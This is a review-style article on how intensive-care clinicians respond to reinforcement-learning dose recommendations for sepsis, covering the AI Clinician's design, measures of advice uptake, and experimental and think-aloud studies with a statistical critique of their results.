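# How clinicians respond to reinforcement-learning treatment recommendations

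## What does a reinforcement-learning system recommend, and who decides?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system to choose a sequence of actions that brings the highest total reward. In hospital medicine, the actions are treatments and the reward is usually the patient's survival. Researchers have built RL systems that take in a patient's measurements and recommend a drug dose for the next few hours. A doctor sees the recommendation and decides what the patient gets, so the effect on patients depends on both how good the recommendations are and what doctors do with them.

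Research on how doctors respond to reinforcement-learning recommendations is recent, and there is little of it. Nearly all of it concerns sepsis in intensive care units (ICUs), and most of it uses or imitates one system, the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

### Sepsis, fluid and vasopressors

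Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. The *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), the international guideline on treating it, gives about 49 million cases and 13 million sepsis-related deaths a year. Doctors treat the infection with antibiotics. They often also have to raise the patient's blood pressure, because if it falls too low, too little blood reaches the organs. They do this mainly with intravenous fluid, which adds volume to the circulation, and vasopressors, usually noradrenaline, which narrow the blood vessels.

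Too much fluid can collect in the lungs and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, as Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, and heart failure or a kidney injury can limit how much of either a patient can safely have. The 2026 guideline favours fluids before vasopressors when low blood pressure persists, according to the overview in NEJM Clinician.

That settles the order for a typical patient but leaves most of the decision open. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) listed questions that decades of research had not answered: how much fluid an individual needs, which patients need a vasopressor and when to start it, how to balance the two, and what blood pressure to aim for. Randomised trials of different pressure targets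 had found no difference in deaths. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues describe much the same uncertainty seven years later.

Even careful doctors therefore make different decisions. Guidelines reflect what worked better on average across many patients, and a given patient may not be average. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues followed six care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals of one hospital system and saw practice vary dramatically from unit to unit. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) includes a case from hospital records of a 63-year-old woman with sepsis who had low blood pressure and had already received fluid and a vasopressor. Her doctor raised the vasopressor and left the fluid unchanged. Most of the senior ICU physicians who later decided on the same case without AI advice did the reverse.

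### How the AI Clinician arrives at a dose

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, covers RL as well as systems that forecast how much fluid a patient will need and systems that estimate whether a patient will respond to it. The doctor has to work out what to do about those predictions, whereas an RL system recommends a treatment.

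*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested the AI Clinician's advice on doctors. It reports that the system learned from the records of 17,083 ICU patients with sepsis in MIMIC-III, an anonymised database of admissions in Boston between 2001 and 2012. The system's rule for choosing treatments is an offline-learned policy, meaning that it was learned only from past records, without treating anyone.

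The developers first divided each patient's record into four-hour blocks. Each block had 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and the drugs given. Four hours is a long time in intensive care, and the 2019 reply concedes that the interval is "quite coarse". The developers chose it as a compromise between the data they had and the sudden changes they wanted to capture.

A clustering algorithm then grouped blocks with similar values into 750 "states". A new patient goes into the state whose average values are closest to their own. Two patients in the same state get the same recommendation, however different they look at the bedside, and anything outside the recorded variables cannot change the recommendation.

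The developers defined 25 possible actions by combining five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The lowest level of each is no drug, and the other four are quarters of the range of doses that doctors had given. The top fluid level is anything over 530 ml in four hours.

The system receives a reward only at the end of a patient's record, of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. It deliberately gets no credit for improvements along the way, such as better blood pressure. To explain this choice, the 2019 reply cites trials in which treatments that improved short-term numbers led to worse survival, and says doctors too often give extra fluid to make the numbers look good.

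For every state and action, the developers counted how often patients had moved on to each other state. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the system could not choose treatments doctors had hardly ever tried. From these counts an algorithm computes the Q-value of each action in each state. The Q-value is the estimated future reward if the patient gets that action now and the policy makes every choice afterwards:

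$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots\right]$$

In this formula, *s* is the state, *a* the action, π the policy, and $r_1, r_2, \dots$ the rewards in successive blocks. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for a little less. Every reward except the last is zero, so if we ignore the discount, a Q-value of 80 corresponds to a 90% chance of survival (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100), and a Q-value of 0 to a 50% chance. The developers set γ to 0.99, so survival three days ahead still counts for more than 80 of its 100 points.

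The algorithm, policy iteration, starts with a random policy, calculates its Q-values, switches each state to the action with the highest value, and repeats these steps until the policy stops changing. The final policy is the action with the highest Q-value in each of the 750 states. Each action combines a fluid level and a vasopressor level, and the system shows the doctor the median dose for each.

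Those two numbers can look more definite than they are. When Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues retrained the system on a newer version of the Boston database, they noticed that it often gave several actions similar Q-values. The recommended dose may have scored only slightly higher than the alternatives, and clinicians who see only the dose can't tell.

The developers imagined the system inside a hospital's electronic records, suggesting a course of action while physicians still used their own judgement. According to Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, no RL recommender for sepsis treatment had entered practice by the time they wrote. If one does, the treatment patients receive will depend on both the system and their doctors. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, points out that doctors may accept, modify, delay or ignore a recommendation, which creates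 a joint policy of human and machine that the training procedure never evaluated.

### Why a dose is harder to judge than a diagnosis

Most research on doctors and AI concerns diagnosis, where the advice can usually be checked. For example, a biopsy or a panel of experts can establish whether a scan shows a tumour. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues stress that treatment advice has no such "ground truth". Nobody at the bedside knows the best dose of noradrenaline for the next four hours. The patient's outcome does not reveal it either, because a patient who dies after getting the recommended dose might have died on any other, and many later decisions also affect the outcome.

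Doctors can't dismiss a recommendation just because it looks odd, since the system is only worth installing if it sometimes recommends something different from what they already do. On a test set of 79,073 admissions from other American hospitals, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor, on average, than doctors had given. Patients in that set were on a vasopressor 17% of the time, and would have been on one 30% of the time if doctors had followed the recommendations.

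The evidence for following the policy comes from past patients' records. Komorowski and colleagues could not test their policy on patients, so in 2018 they estimated its value with weighted importance sampling, which averages the outcomes of past patients and gives more weight to those whose doctors' decisions happened to match the policy's recommendations. On the scale from −100 to 100, the estimated value was 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors' own decisions. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

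This evidence is weak because doctors do not choose doses at random. As Zhao notes, the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons that the record only partly captures, so the patients whose doses matched the policy may have had better chances from the start. *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) summarizes a more specific objection from Jeter and colleagues (2019), that the method may recommend dangerous treatment for severely ill patients because the usual actions have consistently low rewards in such patients, while rare ones can get high but noisy values. Komorowski and colleagues replied that these critics had tested a different model on a fraction of the data, but agreed that the AI Clinician was far from a usable medical device.

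In that reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported that in 513 of the 750 states, the recommended action was one that doctors had chosen more than 5% of the time. They offered this as reassurance that the system does not suggest bizarre treatments, and it is somewhat reassuring. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third, the system recommends something that doctors did at most 5% of the time. Doctors could learn the most from the system in these states if it is right, but these are also where it has the fewest examples to learn from. Zhao warns that a policy may recommend rare actions precisely where the data support them least.

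A doctor faces this problem in another case from *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. A 76-year-old woman on a ventilator had low blood pressure. The retrained AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor and no change in fluid. The doctor who had treated her gave more fluid and did not change the vasopressor, and most of the senior physicians who saw the case without advice did the same. The recommendation may reflect a real pattern that individual doctors miss, in which case earlier vasopressors would have served her better, or it may be an artefact of which patients got vasopressors in Boston. The doctor has to judge whether an unusual dose is better or harmful without the information needed to be sure.

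### Automation bias and under-reliance

A doctor can err by accepting a bad recommendation or by rejecting a good one. Automation bias, a term from aviation research, is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without seeking or heeding contrary information. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

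The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is to dismiss good advice. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, another review, calls this algorithm aversion. The usual view, which Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues take from earlier experiments, is that novices rely too much on bad advice and experienced clinicians dismiss advice whatever its quality. But in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an experiment on ear infections, both failings were weaker in experienced doctors. The index of automation bias was 1.4 among medical students and 0.9 among doctors with at least eleven years of practice, and the index of harmful aversion was 1.1 and 0.68 respectively (values above 1 mean that the failing predominates).

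All of these numbers depend on knowing the right answer. Nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary sepsis dose, so an override (a decision not to follow some or all of a recommendation) doesn't by itself show whether the clinician made a mistake or was right to depart from the recommendation.

For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues wrote all the doses themselves, including some extreme under- and overdoses, and showed them to 38 ICU doctors in a mock ward as the output of an AI. Invented doses let researchers count errors, but only gross ones. A sister paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), examines in more detail where doctors look during such a simulation.

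Two main studies examine how clinicians respond to a trained policy. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues showed 86 ICU doctors on-screen cases with doses from the original AI Clinician. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 ICU clinicians to think aloud as they worked through four cases with advice from their retrained version. In a 2026 study by Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, the 25 physicians in the main experiment saw information that a model had drawn from similar past patients, such as what the patients' doctors had done and how often the patients had died. That study did not use an RL policy.

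## How far does a recommendation move the dose a doctor prescribes?

Researchers measure the influence of a recommended dose in four main ways: concordance, the difference in dose between groups of doctors, the change in one doctor's dose after seeing the advice, and weight of advice. The same prescriptions can look heavily influenced on one measure and barely influenced on another. Most of the numbers for sepsis come from researchers at Imperial College London, some of whom also developed the AI Clinician.

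### What each measure captures

Concordance is the share of decisions that match the advice. It is easy to calculate, even from old records, but it includes matching doses that doctors would have chosen anyway. Suppose 60% of doctors who see a recommendation choose the recommended dose, as do 50% of doctors who haven't seen it. The recommendation then raised concordance by 10 percentage points.

Concordance also depends on what counts as a match. If a match means the same level on the AI Clinician's scale, a doctor who gives 600 ml of fluid in four hours and one who gives 2,000 ml both match a recommendation at the top level. On a stricter definition, a doctor who moves most of the way to the recommended dose counts as a mismatch, just like one who ignores it. Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) object to yes-or-no measures for this reason in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human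 Trust in AI Recommendations*. Using the AI Clinician as their example, they point out that a doctor who disagrees with the recommended dose can settle anywhere between it and their own. They also distrust questionnaires, because people's reports of their own trust are inconsistent and lean towards what sounds desirable, so they prefer to measure how far a person's answer moves.

Researchers can measure the shift between groups by having some doctors decide on a case without advice and others decide on the same case with it, then comparing the doses. With this design, nobody has to commit to a dose before seeing the advice, but we never learn what a particular doctor would have prescribed otherwise. If the advice leads half the doctors to add 100 ml/h and the other half to subtract 100 ml/h, the average dose doesn't change. Since doctors differ a lot in how they treat sepsis, the two groups'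 averages will also differ somewhat even if the advice has no effect.

In a before-and-after design, each doctor chooses a dose, sees the advice and then chooses again. Shafti and colleagues call the difference between the two doses the "response shift". Each doctor serves as their own baseline, so differences between doctors don't distort the comparison. But a doctor who has already chosen a dose, perhaps out loud in front of a colleague, may not want to abandon it. A doctor may also change the dose simply because someone asked twice. To measure how often that happens, researchers would need a group that reconsiders without any advice.

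Weight of advice divides the change in dose by the largest change that the advice called for:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{advised dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

Suppose a doctor plans to give fluid at 100 ml/h, the system recommends 300, and the doctor settles on 150. The doctor has moved 50 of a possible 200 ml/h, so the weight is 0.25.

Suppose two doctors both plan to give noradrenaline at 0.10 mcg/kg/min (micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute). Doctor A sees a recommendation of 0.60 and goes up to 0.18, which gives a weight of advice of 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16. Doctor B sees a recommendation of 0.12 and goes up to 0.11, which gives a weight of 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5. By this measure, the advice influenced doctor B about three times as strongly, but doctor A's patient gets an increase eight times as large. Weight of advice measures how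 far a doctor defers to the recommendation, not how much the patient's dose changes.

In a mock ward, Festor and colleagues gave doctors made-up treatment recommendations, some of them deliberately extreme. Doctors changed the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 mcg/kg/min after extreme advice and 0.01 after ordinary advice. However, the weight of advice, meaning how far doctors moved from their initial dose towards the recommended one as a fraction of the gap, did not differ significantly between the two.

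The formula is also undefined when the doctor's first dose equals the advised one, because the denominator is zero. In that case, we can't tell whether the doctor is following the advice or ignoring it. In *Belief Revision and Delusions*, an experiment on how people with schizophrenia take advice, this happened with 2.33% of answers, and the researchers excluded them. They also required the final answer to lie between the first answer and the advice. When the advice is close to the first dose, small changes in the final dose have a large effect on the weight. For example, a doctor who starts at 100 ml/h, is advised to give 110 and rounds up to 120 gets a weight of 2.

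*An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer* found that clinicians gave advice an average weight of 0.44 when it came from an algorithm and 0.31 when it came from another clinician. Doctors gave the algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.40. A doctor who gave a fluid recommendation that weight would move from 100 to 180 ml/h if advised to give 300. But the clinicians in the trial were estimating probabilities rather than deciding on treatment, and they varied widely (the standard deviation was 0.36).

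None of the four measures shows whether the doctor was right to change the dose, which researchers need a reference dose to judge. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) tested a system that does not use RL. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases before and after seeing the system's dose, and three endocrinologists supplied the reference doses. This design can show whether clinicians moved towards or away from the experts' dose, but not whether the experts were right.

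### The experiment with 86 doctors

The 86 doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' study had all worked in an adult ICU within the previous six months. Thirty-one were senior, 42 intermediate and 13 junior, with a median of 11 years' experience. The researchers recruited whoever was available and willing, so the sample may not represent ICU doctors in general.

The 24 cases were real patients from the AI Clinician's training database. The researchers chose 12 by hand to cover different degrees of disagreement between the system and the doctors who had treated the patients. The system's vasopressor and fluid doses were both similar to what the patient had received in three of these cases. Only the vasopressor dose was similar in another three, only the fluid dose in three more, and neither dose in the last three. The researchers picked the other 12 with a clustering algorithm to represent the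 database as a whole, and these patients were less sick.

Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer. The first four were for practice and were the same for everyone. In each of the other 12, the doctor chose a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose for the next hour in one of four conditions, or arms:

- **Baseline:** the patient's data and nothing else.
- **Peer doses:** the data plus a plot of what doctors in the database had given to patients in the same state.
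- **AI:** the data plus the AI Clinician's two recommended doses, as plain text with no range or indication of certainty.
- **AI with explanation:** the recommended doses plus a short account of what they were based on.

Every doctor saw cases in all four arms, with different patients in each, and different doctors saw the same patient in different arms. Doctors spent about 80 seconds per case in every arm.

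Nagendran and colleagues reported how far the doses in each of the other arms lay from the baseline doses for the same patients (SD is the standard deviation):

| Arm | Fluid shift, ml/h | p | Vasopressor shift, mcg/kg/min | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer doses | 70 (SD 86) | 0.872 | 0.04 (SD 0.06) | 0.201 |
| AI | 90 (SD 83) | 0.002 | 0.05 (SD 0.09) | 0.010 |
| AI with explanation | 85 (SD 60) | 0.007 | 0.05 (SD 0.09) | 0.002 |

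They concluded that the AI's advice strongly influenced prescriptions and that the explanation did not add to that influence. Taken at face value, the 90 ml/h is a substantial amount of fluid, because the AI Clinician's highest fluid level begins at about 130 ml/h.

### How much of the shift is chance?

Taking the average shift at face value is a problem because it is calculated from absolute differences. A dose 50 ml/h above the baseline and a dose 50 ml/h below it both count as a shift of 50 and don't cancel out, so the average will be above zero even if the doctors ignore everything on the screen.

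We can estimate how far above. In their later eye-tracking study, Nagendran and colleagues measured how much 19 ICU doctors differed before they had seen any advice. Their fluid doses lay on average 217 ml/h from the mean for the same simulated patient. In the experiment with 86 doctors, each case received about 43 decisions (86 × 12 / 24), which the arms had to share, so each group contained perhaps ten to twenty doctors. If the doses follow a bell curve and doctors vary by an average of 217 ml/h, the averages of two groups of *n* doctors will typically differ by

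$$217\times\sqrt{2/n}\ \text{ml/h}$$

through chance alone. That is about 70 ml/h for groups of twenty and 97 ml/h for groups of ten, which is the size of the reported shifts.

This calculation is rough, because the patients were different and doctors may well vary less at a computer than in a mock ward. It also assumes that the published figures come from comparing group averages case by case. Still, it means that a shift of 90 ml/h is not, by itself, evidence that the advice affected the dose.

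The peer arm supports this. Its shift was 70 ml/h, not far below the AI's, yet its p-value was 0.872. If the standard deviation of 86 describes the spread over 24 cases, a test of whether 70 differs from zero would give a p-value well below 0.01. So the p-values must come from a different comparison, presumably of the average doses in the two arms, where increases and decreases can cancel out. If so, seeing the peer doses did not detectably raise or lower prescribed doses overall, but seeing the AI's doses did. The p-values are then the evidence that the AI's advice had an effect, and we can learn little from the 90 ml/h about how large it was.

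The AI's effect on the fluid dose could be much larger than the 20 ml/h gap between the average absolute differences of 70 and 90, because in some cases chance pushes the dose the opposite way and cancels part of the effect. If chance alone produced an average of 70, it would take a real shift of nearly 70 ml/h in every case to raise the average to 90. But the gap could itself be due to chance. With standard deviations of 83 and 86 over 24 cases, its standard error is about 24 ml/h if we treat the arms as independent. The true effect could therefore be small, or it could be most of the 90 ml/h.

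The peer arm isn't a perfect measure of chance either, since doctors may have adjusted their doses in response to what their peers had done. Comparing it with the AI arm also can't show whether doctors prefer advice from a machine, because doctors saw a distribution of peer doses but a single AI dose, and the two often pointed to different doses. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that the peer and AI suggestions differed in size and aren't directly comparable, though they still describe the AI as the more influential source.

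Nagendran and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons. The table contains six tests, and each additional test makes it more likely that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by chance. A simple correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0083 here. Both fluid results for the AI arms are below that threshold (0.002 and 0.007), as is the vasopressor result for AI with explanation (0.002). The vasopressor result for plain AI advice (0.010) is slightly above it. So the evidence that the AI's doses changed prescriptions remains reasonably strong, and is stronger for fluid than for vasopressors.

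### What happens when the same doctor decides twice

A before-and-after design avoids much of this trouble, because a doctor who ignores the advice is recorded as making no change. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, 38 doctors each saw six patients. For each patient, they told a nurse, played by a researcher, what they would prescribe for the next hour. They then saw the AI's doses, rated how far they agreed with them, and prescribed again. They changed the dose of at least one of the two drugs in 105 of 228 trials, or 46% (95% confidence interval 40% to 52%).

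After ordinary advice, doctors shifted the fluid dose by an average of 80 ml/h. That is close to the 90 ml/h in the on-screen experiment, but here chance differences between doctors cannot explain the shift. If the average includes trials in which the doctor changed nothing, the changes doctors did make must have been much larger, perhaps 170 ml/h on average (80 / 0.46). The typical response may therefore have been either no change or a large one.

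The 80 ml/h change was smaller than the differences between doctors. In the eye-tracking study, which covered 19 of these 38 doctors, first doses were on average 217 ml/h from the group mean, so how much fluid a patient got depended more on which doctor was prescribing than on how much that doctor changed the dose after seeing the advice. Even after ordinary advice, final fluid doses were on average 171 ml/h away from what the AI had recommended, so many doctors who moved did not go all the way, or started too far away to get close.

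None of the doctors in this simulation reconsidered a dose without advice, so we can't say how many of the 105 changes they would have made anyway. The five-point agreement rating may also have encouraged changes, since a doctor who has just agreed with a recommended dose has some reason to move toward it.

*Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) also had doctors decide twice, but with advice from a trained RL system instead of invented doses. The system recommended how much radiation to give for the rest of a patient's treatment. Nine doctors chose doses for eight patients with lung cancer, and eight doctors chose doses for nine patients with liver cancer, first without help and then with the system's recommended dose and its predictions of benefit and harm. They changed 41 of 72 lung decisions (57%) and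 34 of 72 liver decisions (47%).

Yet when Niraula and colleagues tested whether the average dose had changed, doctor by doctor and patient by patient, they found no significant difference in most of the tests. One reason is that each test covered only eight or nine decisions, too few to detect anything but a large effect. Another is that increases and decreases partly cancelled. In lung cancer, 31 of the 41 changes raised the dose and the rest lowered it, while in liver cancer 25 of the 34 lowered it. A signed average can therefore hide real influence, whereas absolute shifts make chance variation look like influence.

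### Does advice make doctors more alike?

One hope for decision support is that it will reduce the differences between doctors. In the experiment with 86 doctors, those who saw a recommendation varied more in the doses they prescribed when the recommended dose was above what doctors in the baseline arm gave, and less when it was below. Nagendran and colleagues found this pattern in the peer arm and both AI arms.

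They didn't establish why, but part of it may be simple arithmetic. Suppose that for a certain patient doctors give an average of 100 ml/h without advice, with a standard deviation of 100, and that half of them adopt any advice completely while the other half ignore it. If the advice is 300, the doctors split into a group at 300 and a group still scattered around 100, and the standard deviation rises to 122. If the advice is 0, the two groups end up closer together and the standard deviation falls to 87. In general, if a doctor's weight of advice *w* is unrelated to their first dose,

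$$\text{variance after advice}=E\left[(1-w)^2\right]\sigma^2+\mathrm{Var}(w)\,(A-\mu)^2$$

where *A* is the advised dose, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the doses without advice. Partial adoption shrinks the first term, which brings doctors together. Disagreement about whether to adopt feeds the second term, which drives them apart, and this term grows with the square of the distance between the advice and usual practice. Since a dose can't go below zero, advice to give less can never be very far from usual practice. Advice to give more can be.

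If this is right, the AI Clinician might make doctors' fluid doses more alike and their vasopressor doses less alike, because it tends to recommend less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors give. Nagendran and colleagues pooled both drugs on one scale when they plotted the pattern, so their results can't confirm this.

Agreement among the cancer doctors went up. Niraula and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when doctors' doses for the same patient have little in common and 1 when they are identical. For a single doctor's decisions, it rose from 0.10 to 0.20 in lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 in liver cancer. A value of 0.20 is still very little agreement, and these doctors mostly gave different doses even with the same recommendation. The confidence intervals before and after also overlap widely.

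### Which doctors move more?

Nagendran and colleagues found little sign that doctors who like AI follow it more closely, or that experienced doctors follow it less. Before the experiment, they asked the doctors four questions about AI and combined the answers into one score, which captured 69% of the variation in the answers. They compared this score with the distance between each prescribed dose and the AI's dose. Doctors more enthusiastic about AI prescribed doses very slightly closer to the AI's, with correlations of −0.078 for fluid (p = 0.075) and −0.074 for vasopressors (p = 0.092).

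The correlation between years of experience and distance was practically zero for fluid (0.001) and −0.086 for vasopressors (p = 0.047). Nagendran and colleagues describe the vasopressor result as no significant association, although 0.047 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Their conclusion is still sensible, because a correlation of −0.086 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in distance, and correcting for the four tests would lower the threshold to 0.0125. The p-value is also about what 500 independent prescriptions would give, which suggests that the calculation treated prescriptions by the same doctor as if they came from different doctors. Allowing for that would probably weaken the result further.

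Contrary to the usual expectation, more experienced doctors ended up slightly closer to the AI's vasopressor dose. But a senior doctor whose usual dose is similar to the AI's will appear to have followed the recommendation even if it had no effect. A study in which each doctor decides only once can't distinguish this prior agreement from the AI's influence.

The distance between the doctor's own dose and the recommended dose seems to matter more. Niraula and colleagues found that doctors changed their first dose more when the system's dose was further from it, with rank correlations of 0.53 in lung cancer and 0.60 in liver cancer. In an experiment by Shafti and colleagues, 167 people recruited online predicted school pupils' grades, saw an AI's prediction and revised their own. People whose first predictions were further from the true grade revised them more (r = 0.31). Shafti and colleagues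 take this to mean that people rely more on an AI when they are worse at the task.

That may be so, but people whose first answer is far off may also move more simply because they usually have further to go to reach a good AI's answer. If everybody moved 30% of the way to the advice, those who started furthest from it would still move the most. The correlations in the cancer study have a further problem, because the doctor's first dose is used to calculate both the distance from the advice and the change in dose. A doctor who enters an odd dose by mistake and corrects it on a second look will show a large distance from the advice and a large change towards it, even without reading it.

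Individual doctors still differed widely. In the lung cancer cases, at least one doctor changed all of their decisions and two changed none. Neither experience nor general enthusiasm for AI explains much of the variation among the 86 ICU doctors, who were making different decisions about a different disease. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the patient may matter more than the doctor.

### Agreement and acceptability

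A doctor may find a dose acceptable but still prescribe a different one. Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal (2020) scored acceptability and choice separately in a pilot study reported in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care*. They asked three ICU consultants to review the records of ten patients and prescribe fluid and vasopressors. The consultants also stated how uncertain they were about each dose, so every answer was a bell curve instead of a single number. The consultants did not see any recommendations. The researchers later compared their answers with the dose the patient had received, the dose recommended by the AI Clinician's method, and the dose recommended by a newer RL model.

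The agreement score (P-score) is high when a dose is near the peak of the consultants' curves, which marks the dose they would most likely have prescribed. The acceptability score (C-score) is the share of consultants whose curve includes the dose anywhere in its range. Two doses can have the same C-score even if the consultants would have been much more likely to prescribe one of them. Li and colleagues also counted how often a dose fell outside all three consultants' ranges.

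| Drug and score | Dose really given | AI Clinician's method | Newer RL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid: agreement | 0.454 | 0.434 | 0.448 |
| Fluid: acceptability | 0.578 | 0.622 | 0.644 |
| Fluid: outside all three ranges | 13.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Vasopressor: agreement | 0.584 | 0.286 | 0.488 |
| Vasopressor: acceptability | 0.700 | 0.467 | 0.644 |
| Vasopressor: outside all three ranges | 3.3% | 23.3% | 3.3% |

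The consultants were slightly less likely to have chosen the AI Clinician's fluid doses than the doses actually given, but slightly more likely to find them acceptable. The AI Clinician's vasopressor doses did much worse, and fewer than half of the consultants' ranges included them. The percentages are consistent with 30 decision points and, if so, about seven of the vasopressor recommendations were doses that none of the three consultants would have given. A concordance figure alone would not distinguish a dose that doctors consider reasonable but not their first choice from one they would refuse.

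A doctor can adopt a recommended dose without much discomfort if it is within the range they find acceptable. If the dose is outside that range, the doctor is more likely to move only part of the way towards it or not at all. But Li and colleagues say that recommendations must also differ enough from usual practice to improve care. Their newer model scored better on vasopressors partly because they trained it to stay close to what doctors had done in the past.

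Three consultants are far too few to establish how acceptable either system is, and Li and colleagues ran the pilot mainly to test the method. The scores for the real doses are a reason not to treat the consultants as the standard. In 13.3% of the decisions, the fluid a doctor actually gave was outside the range of all three. Li and colleagues suggest that the records may be missing something that happened to these patients.

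## When do doctors accept, reject or adapt a recommendation, and why?

A prescription doesn't show the doctor's reasoning. A doctor who departs from a recommendation may have found a fault in it or hardly read it. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues therefore asked 24 ICU clinicians to think aloud as they made decisions with the retrained AI Clinician. Fifteen were attending physicians, the most senior doctors in an American ICU. Three were fellows, who are still training in intensive care, and six were advanced practice providers, who are not doctors but make many of the same treatment decisions. All worked in one large academic hospital system in the eastern United States.

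### Four patients chosen for disagreement

The researchers searched the newer Boston database for moments when the system recommended one treatment but doctors had most often given another to patients in the same state. They chose four cases to challenge clinicians' judgement, so the results don't measure how often doctors would agree with the system about ordinary patients. The last column of the table shows what most attendings in the study who saw the patient without advice chose.

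| Patient | AI's recommendation | Treating doctor's decision | Most attendings without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 76, on a ventilator, low blood pressure | Fluid unchanged, more vasopressor | More fluid, vasopressor unchanged | More fluid, vasopressor unchanged |
| Woman of 39, diabetes and poor kidney function | More fluid, more vasopressor | More fluid, vasopressor unchanged | More fluid, vasopressor unchanged |
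| Man of 74, heart failure, on a high vasopressor dose | More fluid, less vasopressor | More fluid, less vasopressor | More fluid, less vasopressor |
| Woman of 63, low blood pressure after earlier treatment | More fluid, vasopressor unchanged | Fluid unchanged, more vasopressor | More fluid, vasopressor unchanged |

Each clinician decided on all four patients, who came in random order. Clinicians made the first decision without advice. For the second, they saw the recommended doses as text. For the third, they saw the doses and a chart of the measurements that had placed the patient in their state. For the fourth, they saw the doses and a chart ranking five possible treatments. Because the advice formats always came in this order, a difference between the first decision and the later ones could come from practice or tiredness instead of the advice.

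The system recommended exact doses, but clinicians could only choose to start or increase each drug, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged. This made their answers easy to compare, but it also meant that a clinician who planned to give a litre of fluid counted as agreeing with a recommendation to give 75 ml.

### How often clinicians agreed with the system

Even on this generous definition, clinicians made the same choice as the system for both drugs in only 10 of the 24 decisions with advice (42%). They matched it by coincidence in 8 of the 24 decisions without advice (33%). Agreement with the attendings' majority choice was lower with advice (50%) than without it (63%). Neither difference was statistically significant.

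Part of the fall from 63% is probably an artefact. The attendings' majority comes from the decisions made without advice, so those decisions helped set the standard that the researchers then compared them with. Fifteen attendings each decided on one patient without advice, or about four attendings per patient. Clinicians who had no part in setting that majority would probably agree with it less often, even without AI advice.

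In 36 of the 72 decisions with advice, the clinician departed from the attendings' majority choice, and only 6 of those 36 fully matched the AI. For the 74-year-old man and the 63-year-old woman, the AI recommended what the majority chose, so a clinician who departed from the majority could not match the AI. Subject to that limitation, the advice seems to have moved clinicians away from the usual choice without getting them to follow it.

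The published rates allow a rough estimate for the other two patients. About 30 of the 72 decisions matched the AI. Six of those departed from the majority, so the other 24 matched both the AI and the majority, which was possible only for the man of 74 and the woman of 63. If each patient came up equally often with advice, those two account for 36 decisions, and clinicians matched the AI in two thirds of them. For the women of 76 and 39, following the AI meant departing from usual practice. Of the 36 decisions about them, 6 matched the AI, 12 matched the majority and 18 matched neither.

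Clinicians seldom adopted the whole recommendation when it conflicted with what their colleagues would do. Half of their decisions in those cases matched neither the recommendation nor their colleagues' likely choice, and the recordings help to explain what clinicians did instead.

### Ignoring, negotiating, considering, relying

The sessions produced 12.6 hours of recordings. Two team members went through the transcripts and marked where clinicians engaged with the advice, which parts they took up and what reasons they gave. The team then sorted the clinicians into four groups. In this table, "Partly" refers to the decisions left after subtracting those the recommendation did not influence and those in which the clinician adopted all of it.

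| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions with advice | No influence | Partly | Wholly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Rely | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 24 | 72 | 45 | 15 | 12 |

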